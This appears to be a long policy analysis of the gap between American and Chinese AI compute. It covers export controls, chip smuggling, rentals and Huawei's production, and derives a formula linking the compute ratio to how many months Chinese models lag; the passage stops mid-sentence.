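Few developers publish any of these, so analysts have to combine chip sales, company accounts, data center announcements and smuggling reports. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two ways of estimating a national total. Analysts can count the chips China has obtained by any route (supply), or estimate how much compute Chinese companies would need to train their models and serve their users (demand). The supply method will miss chips that buyers have hidden, and it may include chips sitting unused in warehouses. The demand method depends on guesses about how heavily people use each model and how efficiently it runs. If both methods give similar totals, the result is more credible because they have different weaknesses.

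Rented chips are especially hard to count because cloud providers, which rent out computing power over the internet, do not publish how much Chinese customers use. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* therefore sets limits on the amount. According to Epoch AI data it cites, American cloud providers hold about 16 million of the 20 million H100 equivalents sold since 2022. Chinese companies could be using at most the share of those 16 million that American AI developers do not rent. This limit is loose because banks, retailers and other customers also use the remaining chips.

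Companies such as Google and ByteDance use AI chips in many of their products, so an analyst estimating a single developer's compute also has to estimate what share of the company's chips goes to the people who build its frontier models. Outsiders have little evidence about that share, and it can change within weeks if a company moves chips from research to a popular product.

Small differences in date can also distort the comparison. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the performance of the leading machines doubled every nine months. If national chip stocks grow at a similar pace, comparing the American stock in December with the Chinese stock in March of the same year would double the apparent ratio.

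Pilz and Khan's interval is wide because these uncertainties are large. It runs from an American lead of 6 to 1 to one of 18 to 1, and the public evidence can't rule out either. The lower end is their central estimate divided by about 1.7, and the upper end is that estimate multiplied by 1.8.

### ByteDance and the other four

Compute is distributed very unevenly among the top five Chinese developers. Pilz and Khan estimate that Seed, the team that builds models at TikTok's creator, ByteDance, can use about 350,000 B300 equivalents. That is 54% of the five developers' total of 650,000 (5 × the average of 130,000). The other four share 300,000, an average of 75,000 each.

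| Chinese side | B300 equivalents | Average top-five American developer has |
|---|---|---|
| ByteDance's Seed team | 350,000 | 3.9 times as much |
| Average of the top five | 130,000 | 10.5 times as much |
| Average of the four without ByteDance | 75,000 | 18.3 times as much |
| All five together | 650,000 | 2.1 times as much |

The average may not match any one Chinese developer's compute. ByteDance's Seed is much closer to its American competitors than the 10-to-1 ratio suggests, and the other four are much further away. The 18-to-1 ratio describes the position of a typical leading Chinese developer other than ByteDance. It isn't a fair comparison of the two countries, because it leaves out the largest Chinese developer but keeps all five American ones. It matches the top of Pilz and Khan's interval only by coincidence, since that interval reflects uncertainty about the average for all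 five Chinese developers.

The headline ratio therefore depends heavily on the estimate for Seed, and an error in that estimate could move the ratio across most of the interval. If Seed had half as much compute as Pilz and Khan estimate, the Chinese average would fall to 95,000 and the ratio would rise to 14 to 1. If it had twice as much, the average would be 200,000 and the ratio 7 to 1.

Estimates of the compute available to Seed, ByteDance's AI lab, could well be wrong. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) reports that the largest tenant of Chinese data centers does not file the annual report that American regulators require of listed companies. This description fits ByteDance, which is privately owned. The paper also reports that ByteDance's assistant, Doubao, has 345 million monthly users. Serving them takes a lot of chips, and Seed's total depends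 partly on whether an analyst includes those chips.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) considers one objection to a US slowdown, that China might pool its compute while the United States could not. On Pilz and Khan's figures, all five Chinese developers together would have a little less than half as much compute as one average American developer in the top five. Pooling would still give each of the four smaller Chinese developers access to almost nine times its present compute. But the chips would be of different kinds and in different cities, so they would be hard to use for a single training run.

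Compute does not determine which Chinese developer has the best model, either. Moonshot, not ByteDance, led the open-weight models in Raschka's December 2026 comparison.

### Why other estimates differ

Most other recent estimates are lower than 10 to 1, but nearly all fall inside Pilz and Khan's interval.

| Source | What the ratio compares | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | Chips in each country | 11 to 1 |
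| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | Top five developers, processing speed | 10 to 1 |
| Parrack, October 2026 | AI compute as a whole | 9 to 1 |
| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | Chips each country's companies use | 8.1 to 1 |
| Wang, November 2026 | Compute capacity as a whole | about 7 to 1 |
| Rhodium Group, for 2027 | Chips in the United States and chips available to Chinese companies | 6 or 7 to 1 |
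| Pilz and Khan, December 2026 | Top five developers, memory bandwidth | 6.2 to 1 |
| Everlyn and colleagues, end of 2026 | Electrical capacity of all data centers | 2.3 to 1 |

*Recursive Self-Denial*, by the research firm Rhodium Group, estimates each side's compute by a different rule. The American figure covers only chips in the United States, not those that American companies use abroad. The Chinese figure covers everything that Chinese companies can use, including chips rented in other countries. Both choices lower the ratio of American to Chinese compute. If American companies had a sixth of their compute abroad, excluding it would reduce Pilz and Khan's ratio of 8.1 to 1 to about 6.8 to 1, which is within Rhodium's range. The definitions could therefore explain the whole difference between the two estimates, although Rhodium's is also a projection for 2027.

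An older figure from Epoch AI counts clusters by location. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, cites it as showing that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States in May 2025. If all the rest had been in China, the American lead would have been nearly 3 to 1. Other countries have clusters too, so the lead must have been larger. But public data on clusters are incomplete. The dataset in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers more than 500 machines but only 10–20% of the world's capacity. A ratio from such data is reliable only if the data cover a similar share of each country's capacity. If they covered 20% of American capacity and 10% of Chinese capacity, the American-to-Chinese ratio would appear to be twice its true value.

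The lowest figure in the table measures total data center capacity, not AI compute. Everlyn and colleagues expect American data centers to have 56 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2026 and Chinese ones more than 24. These totals include ordinary servers, and a gigawatt supports less computing if the chips are less efficient. Everlyn and colleagues mapped more than 1,000 Chinese facilities because earlier estimates of the country's capacity differed by a factor of 15.

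The highest ratios in the debate count only new chips. The Institute for Progress calculated that the United States would obtain 31 times as much new compute as China in 2026 if no American chips reached China, legally or otherwise. Feith cites another of the institute's estimates, which puts American production for 2026 at 6.89 million B300 equivalents and Huawei's at 160,000 at most, a ratio of at least 43 to 1. Chinese developers also have chips from earlier years, imported Nvidia chips and rented ones, so neither ratio measures what they can use today.

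## What export controls stop and what gets past them

China is short of compute partly because of American policy. Since October 2022, the United States has required licenses to export advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to China. Chinese developers still use many American chips. They buy weaker or older chips legally, buy smuggled ones, and rent others in data centers abroad. Chinese manufacturers, mainly Huawei, supply the rest of their chips.

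### Four years of changing rules

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export controls. Its early measures targeted chipmaking tools and particular companies. In 2019, for example, it added Huawei to the Entity List. Nobody may supply American technology to an organization on that list without a license. The October 2022 rules applied to all of China. According to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, they covered every chip at least as capable as Nvidia's A100, which came out in 2020.

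| Date | Measure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | License requirement | Chips at or above the A100's level, and advanced chipmaking tools |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits | More chips, including some that Nvidia had designed for China |
| December 2024 | License requirement | High-bandwidth memory sold separately |
| April 2025 | License requirement | Nvidia's H20 |
| July 2025 | Reversal | Sales of the H20 allowed again |
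| January 2026 | Licenses on conditions | Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Interim final rule | Remote access, exports to five more countries, and foreign chip factories |

BIS kept lowering the limits because Nvidia kept designing chips that fit them. After the 2022 rules, Nvidia sold China the A800 and H800, versions of its best chips with slower chip-to-chip links. The 2023 rules covered these too, so Nvidia designed the much slower H20. In December 2024, BIS targeted Chinese chipmakers instead by restricting high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor. Huawei had been getting HBM from South Korea.

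Chinese companies bought almost $18 billion worth of H20s before BIS required licenses for them in April 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Those chips had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s. The American government dropped the restriction three months later, but Beijing then restricted H20 imports. Late in 2025 President Trump refused to allow sales of the B30A to China, a planned chip with half the speed of a B300, and on December 8 approved the H200 instead.

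BIS has accepted applications to export the H200 since January 2026. According to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report, the exporter must show that the sale won't leave American buyers short, the Chinese customer must set up procedures to comply with the controls, and the chips must be independently tested in the United States. The licenses reportedly allow at most 75,000 chips per customer, according to *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*. That is about 30,000 B300 equivalents. Leading Chinese developers other than ByteDance can each use about 75,000 B300 equivalents on average, so a full allocation would increase such a developer's compute by 40%.

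### The remote access rule

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent chips they couldn't buy. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* describes how INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up that builds AI for finance and health, used about 2,300 Nvidia Blackwell chips through a Jakarta company that operated them. Nvidia could not sell these chips to China. Nvidia began to limit such arrangements shortly before the government did. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reported in early November that Nvidia's overseas cloud partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese business.

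BIS announced its own rule the next week, and it took effect on November 19. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, which is unusual for an export rule. According to BIS (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around the controls on physical shipments.

#### The test for "significant compute"

Suppliers now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center if they know it will provide "significant compute" to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that the threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). For a single chip:

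TPP = trillions of calculations per second × number of bits in each number

An H100 does about 1,980 trillion calculations a second with 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s (12,000,000 / 15,800), or about 200 B300s, because the B300 is so fast with 4-bit numbers. Either amount is roughly 0.2% of what an average top-five Chinese developer can use. The chips in Jakarta would have been three times the threshold even if each had been no faster than an H100.

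A data center operator can't avoid the test just by dividing the chips between buildings, because the rule adds up the compute of "linked data centers", which share work and data over a network as if they were one. A Chinese developer could still rent 500 H100s at each of several unconnected sites and use them to serve customers or run small experiments, but it could hardly train a frontier model on them.

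The license requirement also applies if a data center first serves other customers and later rents the same chips to Chinese customers. Data centers that already had Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, so the rule may not have ended any existing rentals by early December.

#### Five countries and foreign factories

The rule also requires licenses to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It describes them as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" (quoted in Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). Companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips there without a license if the exporters file monthly reports.

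Another part of the rule covers chips that Chinese companies design and order from foreign factories. TSMC made nearly three million pieces of silicon for Huawei's Ascend AI chips in 2023 and 2024, in breach of the controls. An earlier rule required chip factories and packaging companies to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data center chip unless they could show otherwise. If BIS has not approved or authorized the designer, the new rule removes some of the ways to show that a chip is not restricted. The number of ways left depends on where the designer or its parent company is based.

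#### What the rule leaves open

Recommendation systems for online shops and social media are exempt. Chips used to recommend videos can also train language models, so the exemption could become a loophole if nobody checks how the chips are used.

Data centers inside the United States are a larger gap, because export rules apply to chips that leave the country or are transferred abroad. Two weeks after the rule took effect, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) wrote in *No Red Flags* that Chinese companies could still legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) had warned in May that restricting only foreign data centers would encourage Chinese customers to rent from American ones. It favored closing both routes at once, under a bill that would give BIS authority over cloud services.

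Suppliers reacted before the 90 days were up. According to press reports that Nanos and colleagues cite, Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks suspended loans for data center projects there. Some operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. In the newsletter post *AI*, Parekh (2026) expects the American lead to grow from between three and six months to nine months, which agrees with Ahmed. These are forecasts, since developers have had no time to train a frontier model under the new rule.

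### Smuggled and rented chips

Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, about a third of the country's compute. Its 90% range runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch made two estimates and combined them, giving more weight to the first:

- Indictments and press investigations from 2024 and 2025 allege that the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s went missing or left legal supply chains. Epoch reduced this to allow for false reports and failed shipments, then increased it to allow for undetected cases. It assumed that investigators find about a quarter of all smuggling, but possibly as little as 10% or as much as 80%. The result was about 530,000.
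- Reporters in China counted dealers in smuggled chips and asked how much they sold. Epoch multiplied the number of dealers by the volume per dealer and added an allowance for sales that bypass dealers. The result was about 700,000.

Neither estimate is precise, but they would be unlikely to be so close if one were badly wrong, unless both had the same bias. For 2024 alone, Epoch's median estimate is 169,000 smuggled chips. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank whose method Epoch partly copied, had a similar median of about 140,000, with a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand (CNAS 2025). Smuggled compute tripled in 2025, according to Epoch, though the number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, because many were Blackwells, which are much faster.

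Trade statistics suggest that smuggling continued in 2026. Nanos and colleagues note that China reports importing 75 times as much server equipment from Taiwan, by value, as Taiwan reports sending there. Part of the gap arises because Taiwan records where it ships a server and China records where the server was made, so a server that travels through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which are legal. But servers reaching China through Malaysia and Indonesia cost $350,000 to $450,000 on average, and only AI servers cost that much. Nanos and colleagues value this trade at $11 billion or more in 2026. At $400,000 for a server with eight chips, that would be about 220,000 chips.

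They also estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. If each H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of server and cooling power, 1.5 gigawatts could run about 1.1 million H100s. That is above Epoch's median but within its range.

#### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud provider, accounts for more than a third of the computing power in Epoch's list of allegations. It imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 have the computing power of about 111,000 H100s. US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to Chinese customers, but the gap alone doesn't prove where the chips went, and Epoch's range for how many reached China starts at zero.

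On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department added Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian organizations to the Entity List. Rhodium Group cites reports that the department had paused its investigation and delayed the listing for months. The listing cuts off new supplies of American chips to Megaspeed, but it doesn't recover any that have already reached China.

#### Rented chips

*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts China's rentals between 670,000 and nine million H100 equivalents. The lower limit is the sum of deals that journalists have confirmed. The upper limit is the 16 million held by American cloud providers, minus about five million used by American frontier developers and further deductions. The true figure is probably near the lower limit, and ChinaTalk's analysts estimated about one million.

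ServerNews reports that in October 2026 the Institute for Progress also estimated rentals at one million H100 equivalents for the year. It expected rentals to reach 2.8 million by the end of 2027, and all the compute available to China to rise from 4.6 million to 8.8 million. If the new rule ended every rental, China would have six million, about a third less. The actual loss should be smaller, since the rule doesn't cover data centers in the United States and Chinese companies may find other sources.

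### What Huawei can make

Chinese companies make far fewer AI chips than American companies do, and their chips are slower. On paper, Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of an H200's processing speed, or 0.3 B300 equivalents. According to McGuire, DeepSeek's researchers found that in practice it performed 60% as well as an H100, which would make it equal to 0.24 B300s.

*Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress (IFP), gives forecasts of Huawei's 2026 output that range from 62,000 to 160,000 B300 equivalents. IFP uses the B300's speed with 4-bit numbers, which Huawei's 910C can't use, so it counts a 910C as a fifth of a B300. The forecasts therefore amount to 310,000 to 800,000 Huawei chips, or 93,000 to 240,000 B300 equivalents measured by 16-bit speed. Other Chinese companies together make about half as much as Huawei.

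McGuire predicted in December 2025 that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 on very generous assumptions, and under 3% on more likely ones. The prediction looks accurate so far, since Epoch AI's estimate for 2026, which ServerNews cites, is under 4%.

#### Factories and memory

Huawei's main supplier, the Chinese chipmaker SMIC, can't get the tools to make the most advanced chips. It uses a 7-nanometer process, which Nvidia last used for the A100. More advanced processes fit more circuits into the same area, and without them Huawei can't easily make its chips much faster.

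Many Chinese chips are also defective. IFP cites reports that only 5–20% of Huawei's Ascend chips work, compared with perhaps 60–80% of Nvidia's Blackwells. In 2025 the United States and its partners had 35 to 38 times China's capacity for making advanced processors. If 60% of American chips and 12.5% of Chinese ones work, the advantage in usable chips is 4.8 times larger, or about 170 to 180 times.

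SemiAnalysis is more optimistic about SMIC. It expected the company's advanced capacity to grow from 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and calculated that 20,000 a month would be enough for a very large supply of Ascend processors. IFP and SemiAnalysis disagree about whether China can make enough processors, but they agree about memory. McGuire cites SemiAnalysis' estimate that Huawei could have produced as many as 1.5 million processor pieces in 2025 but finished only 200,000 to 300,000 chips because it lacked high-bandwidth memory (HBM).

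China made almost no high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, and IFP expected it to make enough for only 275,000 Ascend 910C chips in 2026. Any more chips would need stockpiled or smuggled memory. Epoch AI still considered HBM the main obstacle in October 2026.

Some of Huawei's past output also relied on foreign components. As of IFP's October 2025 report, every Ascend chip that analysts were known to have taken apart contained processors from TSMC and memory from Samsung or SK Hynix. Huawei's past production figures therefore partly reflect earlier failures of the controls, and it will need Chinese replacements when its stocks of these components run out.

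Huawei may soon have faster chips. In September 2026 it announced that its Ascend 960DT, a training chip, would be ready in the first quarter of 2027, nine months ahead of schedule. McGuire had described the 960 as Huawei's first chip to surpass Nvidia's H200. But a faster design doesn't solve the memory shortage, and Huawei's largest sites are still small by American standards. Cottier, in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, estimates that an Ascend data center in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

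| Source of Chinese compute | Period | H100 equivalents | B300 equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H20s bought legally | 2024 to April 2025 | 220,000 | 90,000 |
| Smuggled chips | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 | 260,000 |
| Rented chips | 2026 | 1 million | 400,000 |
| Huawei's output | 2026 | 230,000 to 600,000 | 90,000 to 240,000 |

The rows cover different periods, so they can't be added into a total. They also leave out the chips that China bought before the controls, and H200s, for which there is no reliable count.

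#### Beijing's own restrictions

China's government also keeps some American chips out. In the autumn of 2025, regulators stopped companies from buying the H20 and the RTX Pro 6000D, another weakened Nvidia chip. IFP thought the restrictions would be short-lived because China couldn't meet its own demand, and McGuire called the refusal almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Trump approved the much better H200 that December, which fits McGuire's explanation. But a tactic would probably have ended once Washington offered a better chip, and a year later Rhodium still describes Beijing as trying to give up American chips to make China self-reliant.

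Part of China's chip shortage is therefore Beijing's choice, so if the United States decides to sell more chips, Chinese compute might grow by less than the chips on offer would provide.

### What other policies would do

IFP's report on the B30A compares the new compute each country would get in 2026 under different export policies. It assumes that American companies produce 6.89 million B300 equivalents, that Chinese companies produce 167,000, and that American customers get 75% of whatever doesn't go to China. The other 25% goes to the rest of the world. If chips sold to China leave fewer for everyone else, then:

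ratio = 0.75 × (6.89 million − chips reaching China) / (167,000 + chips reaching China)

| American chips reaching China | Share of American output | American advantage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 31 to 1 |
| 276,000 | 4% | 11 to 1 |
| 1.1 million | 16% | 3.4 to 1 |
| 3 million | 44% | 0.9 to 1 |

The 4% is IFP's assumption for smuggling under a complete ban. The 16% is for cautious sales of the B30A, in which China's share of Nvidia's business returns to its level before the controls. In IFP's most extreme case, other American companies also sell comparable chips, and China gets 1.1 times as much new compute as the United States. By the formula above, China would need about three million B300 equivalents to get that much.

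The first chips to leak reduce the American advantage the most. Because China makes so few chips itself, a leak of 4% more than doubles its supply and cuts the advantage by almost two-thirds. The advantage is equally sensitive to Chinese production. If Huawei and its competitors made twice as many chips as IFP assumed, the advantage under a perfect ban would be about 15 to 1.

Trump's decision to allow the H200 instead of the B30A makes less difference than it might seem. IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that without exports or smuggling, the US advantage over China in new compute would be 21 to 49 times, depending on whether developers use the Blackwells' 4-bit speed. Unlimited H200 sales would reduce it to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. A Chinese developer could build an H200 training cluster for about 50% more than an equally powerful one built from B300s.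 McGuire considered a sale of three million H200s in 2026, equivalent to 1.2 million B300s and nearly twice what China's top five developers can use today. The reported limit of 75,000 per customer makes sales on that scale unlikely.

IFP's ratios describe one year of new chips, while Rhodium projects each side's total compute to 2030. In Rhodium's transactional scenario, Trump makes a deal that lets Chinese companies rent compute from large American cloud providers. In its strict scenario, the US government stops smuggling and remote access and withdraws the H200 licenses.

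| Policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transactional | 7 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Strict | 12 to 1 | 17 to 1 | 5 to 1 |

Rhodium's ratio for 2027 is 12 to 1 with the strict measures and 6 to 1 without them, so strict enforcement would halve Chinese compute within about a year. Enforcement that strict would be difficult for a government that took months to list one company. By 2030, China's chip production would matter about as much as American policy. Rhodium thinks an inconsistent policy somewhere between the two scenarios is more likely than either, partly because Trump's advisers disagree and partly because China may retaliate.

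### Do controls make China self-reliant?

Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and others argue that controls defeat their own purpose. A Chinese developer that can't buy from Nvidia must buy from Huawei, which then uses the revenue to develop better chips. Engineers also write software for Huawei's chips that they would otherwise have written for Nvidia's. If China instead depended on American chips, Washington could threaten to withhold them in a crisis.

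Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says that Chinese companies seemed to introduce domestic chips faster as US export controls tightened. Those chips now run popular models, and developers are beginning to train models on them. Huawei announced in February 2026 that it was outselling Nvidia in China. By late November it had become central to the country's AI effort, according to a New York Times report that Parekh cites.

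The timing doesn't prove that export controls were the cause. Demand for AI chips rose everywhere after 2022, so Huawei would have sold more of them even without controls. Chinese leaders also had their own reasons for wanting independence from American suppliers, and they restricted the H20 just when Washington had agreed to allow its sale. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, judged that the H200 decision would help Chinese developers in the short term but did not appear to be changing China's drive to replace American technology. If chip sales don't slow that drive, export controls probably aren't its main cause.

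IFP also replies that Huawei is short of memory and manufacturing capacity, not customers. Huawei can sell every chip it makes, so an H200 sold to Alibaba adds to China's compute without reducing Huawei's sales. This argument is convincing for the next year or two but weaker over a longer period, because a guaranteed market makes it safer for Chinese companies to invest in the memory plants and tools they lack. How quickly those investments succeed also depends on which foreign tools the companies can buy, so IFP wants broader controls on chipmaking machines. The objection about a guaranteed market is much weaker against those controls, because selling China the machines would directly speed up its chip production.

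Rhodium's figures allow a rough test of the objection. If Huang is right that strict enforcement would make Chinese chip production grow fast, while a transactional policy would keep it slow, the American advantage in compute would be 12 to 1 in 2027 under strict enforcement and 7 to 1 under the transactional policy. By 2030 it would be 5 to 1 under either. On these figures, strict enforcement is better for the American lead in compute, unless Chinese production grows even faster than in Rhodium's optimistic case or the years after 2030 matter more than those before. The comparison leaves out Nvidia's lost revenue and any political influence that comes from supplying China.

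A related argument is that scarcity teaches Chinese developers to do more with less. Brookings describes a Chinese industry that concentrates on efficient models and on getting businesses to adopt them, but efficiency doesn't appear to have made up for the shortage of chips. DeepSeek has repeatedly named compute as its biggest constraint, and the latest example McGuire cites is a technical paper from December 2025. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, based on visits to several leading Chinese developers, also concludes that compute shortages were holding them back. Downing reported that a rack of smuggled B300s cost $2.8 million on the black market in November 2026, and buyers would have little reason to pay that if Huawei's chips or better methods were an adequate substitute.

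## Why a large compute lead yields a lag of months

The leading American developers have about ten times as much compute as the leading Chinese ones, but Chinese models are only three to nine months behind. Both figures can be right because each improvement in a model takes much more compute than the last, and a follower can use methods that the leader had to discover. A simple formula uses these two effects to convert a compute ratio into a lag in months.

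### What compute buys

Chips that a developer uses to serve users aren't available for training or experiments, and Chinese developers seem to use a lot of their compute for serving. Azhar and Petrovic (2026), writing on the Chinese site Huxiu about a visit by Americans who work in AI to 14 Chinese AI and robotics companies, put China's usable compute at an eighth of America's. They estimate that more than half of it goes to answering requests from consumers and businesses. By their estimate, Chinese services handled 9,000 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) in February 2026, more than twice as many as the main Western providers. The compute left for training was about what the United States had in mid-2023.

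### Why ten times the compute is not ten times the capability

Early in training, a model learns common patterns such as grammar and often-repeated facts. The patterns it has still to learn are rarer, so it must process far more text to improve by the same amount again. Each equal step in capability requires multiplying the compute, which makes capability a logarithmic function of compute:

capability = k × ln(training compute) + b

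Here k measures how much extra compute helps, and b measures the quality of the methods and data.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimated k with the statistical approach behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, by comparing models within each of three generations of Meta's Llama. Models of one generation share their methods and data but differ in training compute, so the differences in their capability show what compute adds. k averaged 0.168, on a scale where GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65.

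Ten times the compute therefore adds 0.168 × ln 10, or 0.39 units. That is about the gap between OpenAI's o1 (2.28) and GPT-5 (2.65), which came out eight months apart. By the paper's conversion to task length, a gain of that size would let a model handle tasks about four times as long.

The best models improved by 0.55 units a year, so 0.39 units is worth roughly eight months of progress. The three Llama generations gave values of k from 0.12 to 0.20, which would put the lag between six and ten months. The estimate of k rests on only 12 models from one company. However, *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) found a similar pattern in Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, where the logarithm of task length rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

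### The lag formula

Suppose a leading developer releases a model that took an amount of compute F to train. A follower has only F / R at that moment, where R is the compute ratio. The follower's compute then grows by a factor g each year, as the leader's does. Meanwhile, better methods and data reduce the compute needed to match the leader's model by a factor a each year. After L years:

compute the follower has = (F / R) × g^L

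compute the follower needs = F / a^L

The follower can match the model when these are equal, which happens when (g × a)^L = R. Taking logarithms gives:

lag in years = ln R / (ln g + ln a)

With R = 10, g = 4 and a = 3, the lag is 2.30 / (1.39 + 1.10) = 0.93 years, or about 11 months. If the follower knew the methods the leader used for that model but got no later improvements, a would be 1 and the lag would be about 20 months. Shared progress in methods therefore cuts the lag by nearly half.

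The formula does not include k because both developers are on the same curve. The lag is one year when R equals g × a.

### Current values for growth and methods

Recent figures for g are close to the 4 in the example. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's spending on compute was growing fourfold a year in November 2026 and OpenAI's threefold. Spending is an imperfect guide, since a dollar buys more computing power each year. Epoch's chip sales data show that total compute capacity grew more slowly, by a factor of 2.6 in a year. For the leading developers, 3.5 is a reasonable middle estimate.

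The value of a is much less certain. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates from 3 to 60. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* puts it at about 3.5, and Amodei guessed about 4 in 2025, as quoted in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Ho and colleagues' central estimate is 6. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this research and estimates 10, with an 80% range of 2 to 50.

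The estimate of 60 comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). For each level of capability, the paper tracks the least compute any model had used to reach it so far and measures how fast that minimum fell. This method counts everything that reduces the compute needed to catch up, so it suits a question about followers. But it can be far off when few models are available. Epoch gives the example of GPT-5, which came out a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with a fifth of the training compute. A fivefold gain every month would compound to a gain of more than 200 million times in a year.

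The table gives the lag in months for several values. The first column of results uses the older figures from the worked example, and the other three use Epoch's best guess for *a* and the ends of its range.

| Compute ratio | g = 4, a = 3 | g = 3.5, a = 2 | g = 3.5, a = 10 | g = 3.5, a = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 to 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 5 to 1 | 8 | 10 | 5 | 4 |
| 10 to 1 | 11 | 14 | 8 | 5 |
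| 18 to 1 | 14 | 18 | 10 | 7 |

At a compute ratio of 10 to 1, the best current guess is a lag of eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14. The growth rate of compute, g, matters less than the spread of methods. Lowering g from 3.5 to 2.6 adds less than a month to the lag.

### What a change in chip supply is worth

With these current values, doubling the compute ratio adds 2.3 months to the lag, whether the ratio goes from 2 to 4 or from 10 to 20. This can be used to estimate roughly how changes in export policy would affect the lag.

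*6 Graphs That Show Where the U.S. Leads China on AI* (Ostrovsky, 2026) cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security that the January 2026 export rules could let Chinese companies buy 890,000 H200s. That is about 356,000 B300 equivalents, or slightly more than half of what China's top five developers already have.

| Change | Compute ratio | Effect on the lag |
|---|---|---|
| China's top five developers get 890,000 H200s | from 10 to 6.5 | 1.5 months shorter |
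| Chinese companies lose all the chips they are expected to rent by the end of 2027 | from 10 to 15 | 1.3 months longer |
| The United States enforces its controls strictly (Rhodium Group's projection for 2027) | from 6 to 12 | 2.3 months longer |

The second row assumes that the leading developers would lose the same share of their compute as other Chinese companies. The effects would appear only as developers finished new models built with the changed compute supply.

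According to Azhar and Petrovic, Anthropic has argued that export controls could keep American models 12 to 24 months ahead. At current values, a 12-month lead would require a compute ratio of 35 to 1, and a 24-month lead would require more than 1,200 to 1. Chips alone can't produce a lead that long. But if methods reached Chinese developers so slowly that a fell to 2, the present ratio of 10 to 1 would give a lead of 14 months. A lead of 12 to 24 months therefore depends on slowing the spread of methods as well as the supply of chips.

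### Where the formula's assumptions fail

The formula assumes that both sides' compute grows at the same steady rate. If American compute grew 3.5 times a year and Chinese compute 2.5 times, the ratio would rise 40% a year and the lag would grow by about a month a year. American growth could also slow. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers are planning projects that cost far more than their current profits, though it does not expect financing to be the immediate obstacle.

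This estimate also assumes that each developer gives the same share of its compute to its largest run. If a Chinese developer used 40% of its chips for that run and an American one used 20%, a ratio of 10 to 1 would become 5 to 1, and the lag would fall from eight months to five. But serving so many users lowers the share that Chinese developers can give to their largest run. The size of individual sites may matter too. Cottier's comparison of Huawei's Inner Mongolia data center with the largest American one implies a ratio of 14 to 1, which would give a lag of nine months if each country trained its best model at its best domestic site, though Chinese developers can also train on chips abroad.

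CSIS argues that national totals matter less than whether China can concentrate enough chips in one laboratory. *Why America Wins*, from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, uses the same reasoning to explain why a fivefold American lead in compute might leave China only three to six months behind. The formula gives a lag of five months for that ratio even without any extra concentration. If China's five leading developers pooled all their chips, an average American developer would have 2.1 times as much compute as the pool, and the predicted lag would be two and a half months. If the chips could work together efficiently, pooling would help China more than any change in the table above.

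The third assumption is that followers copy new methods at once. If copying takes d years, the formula becomes:

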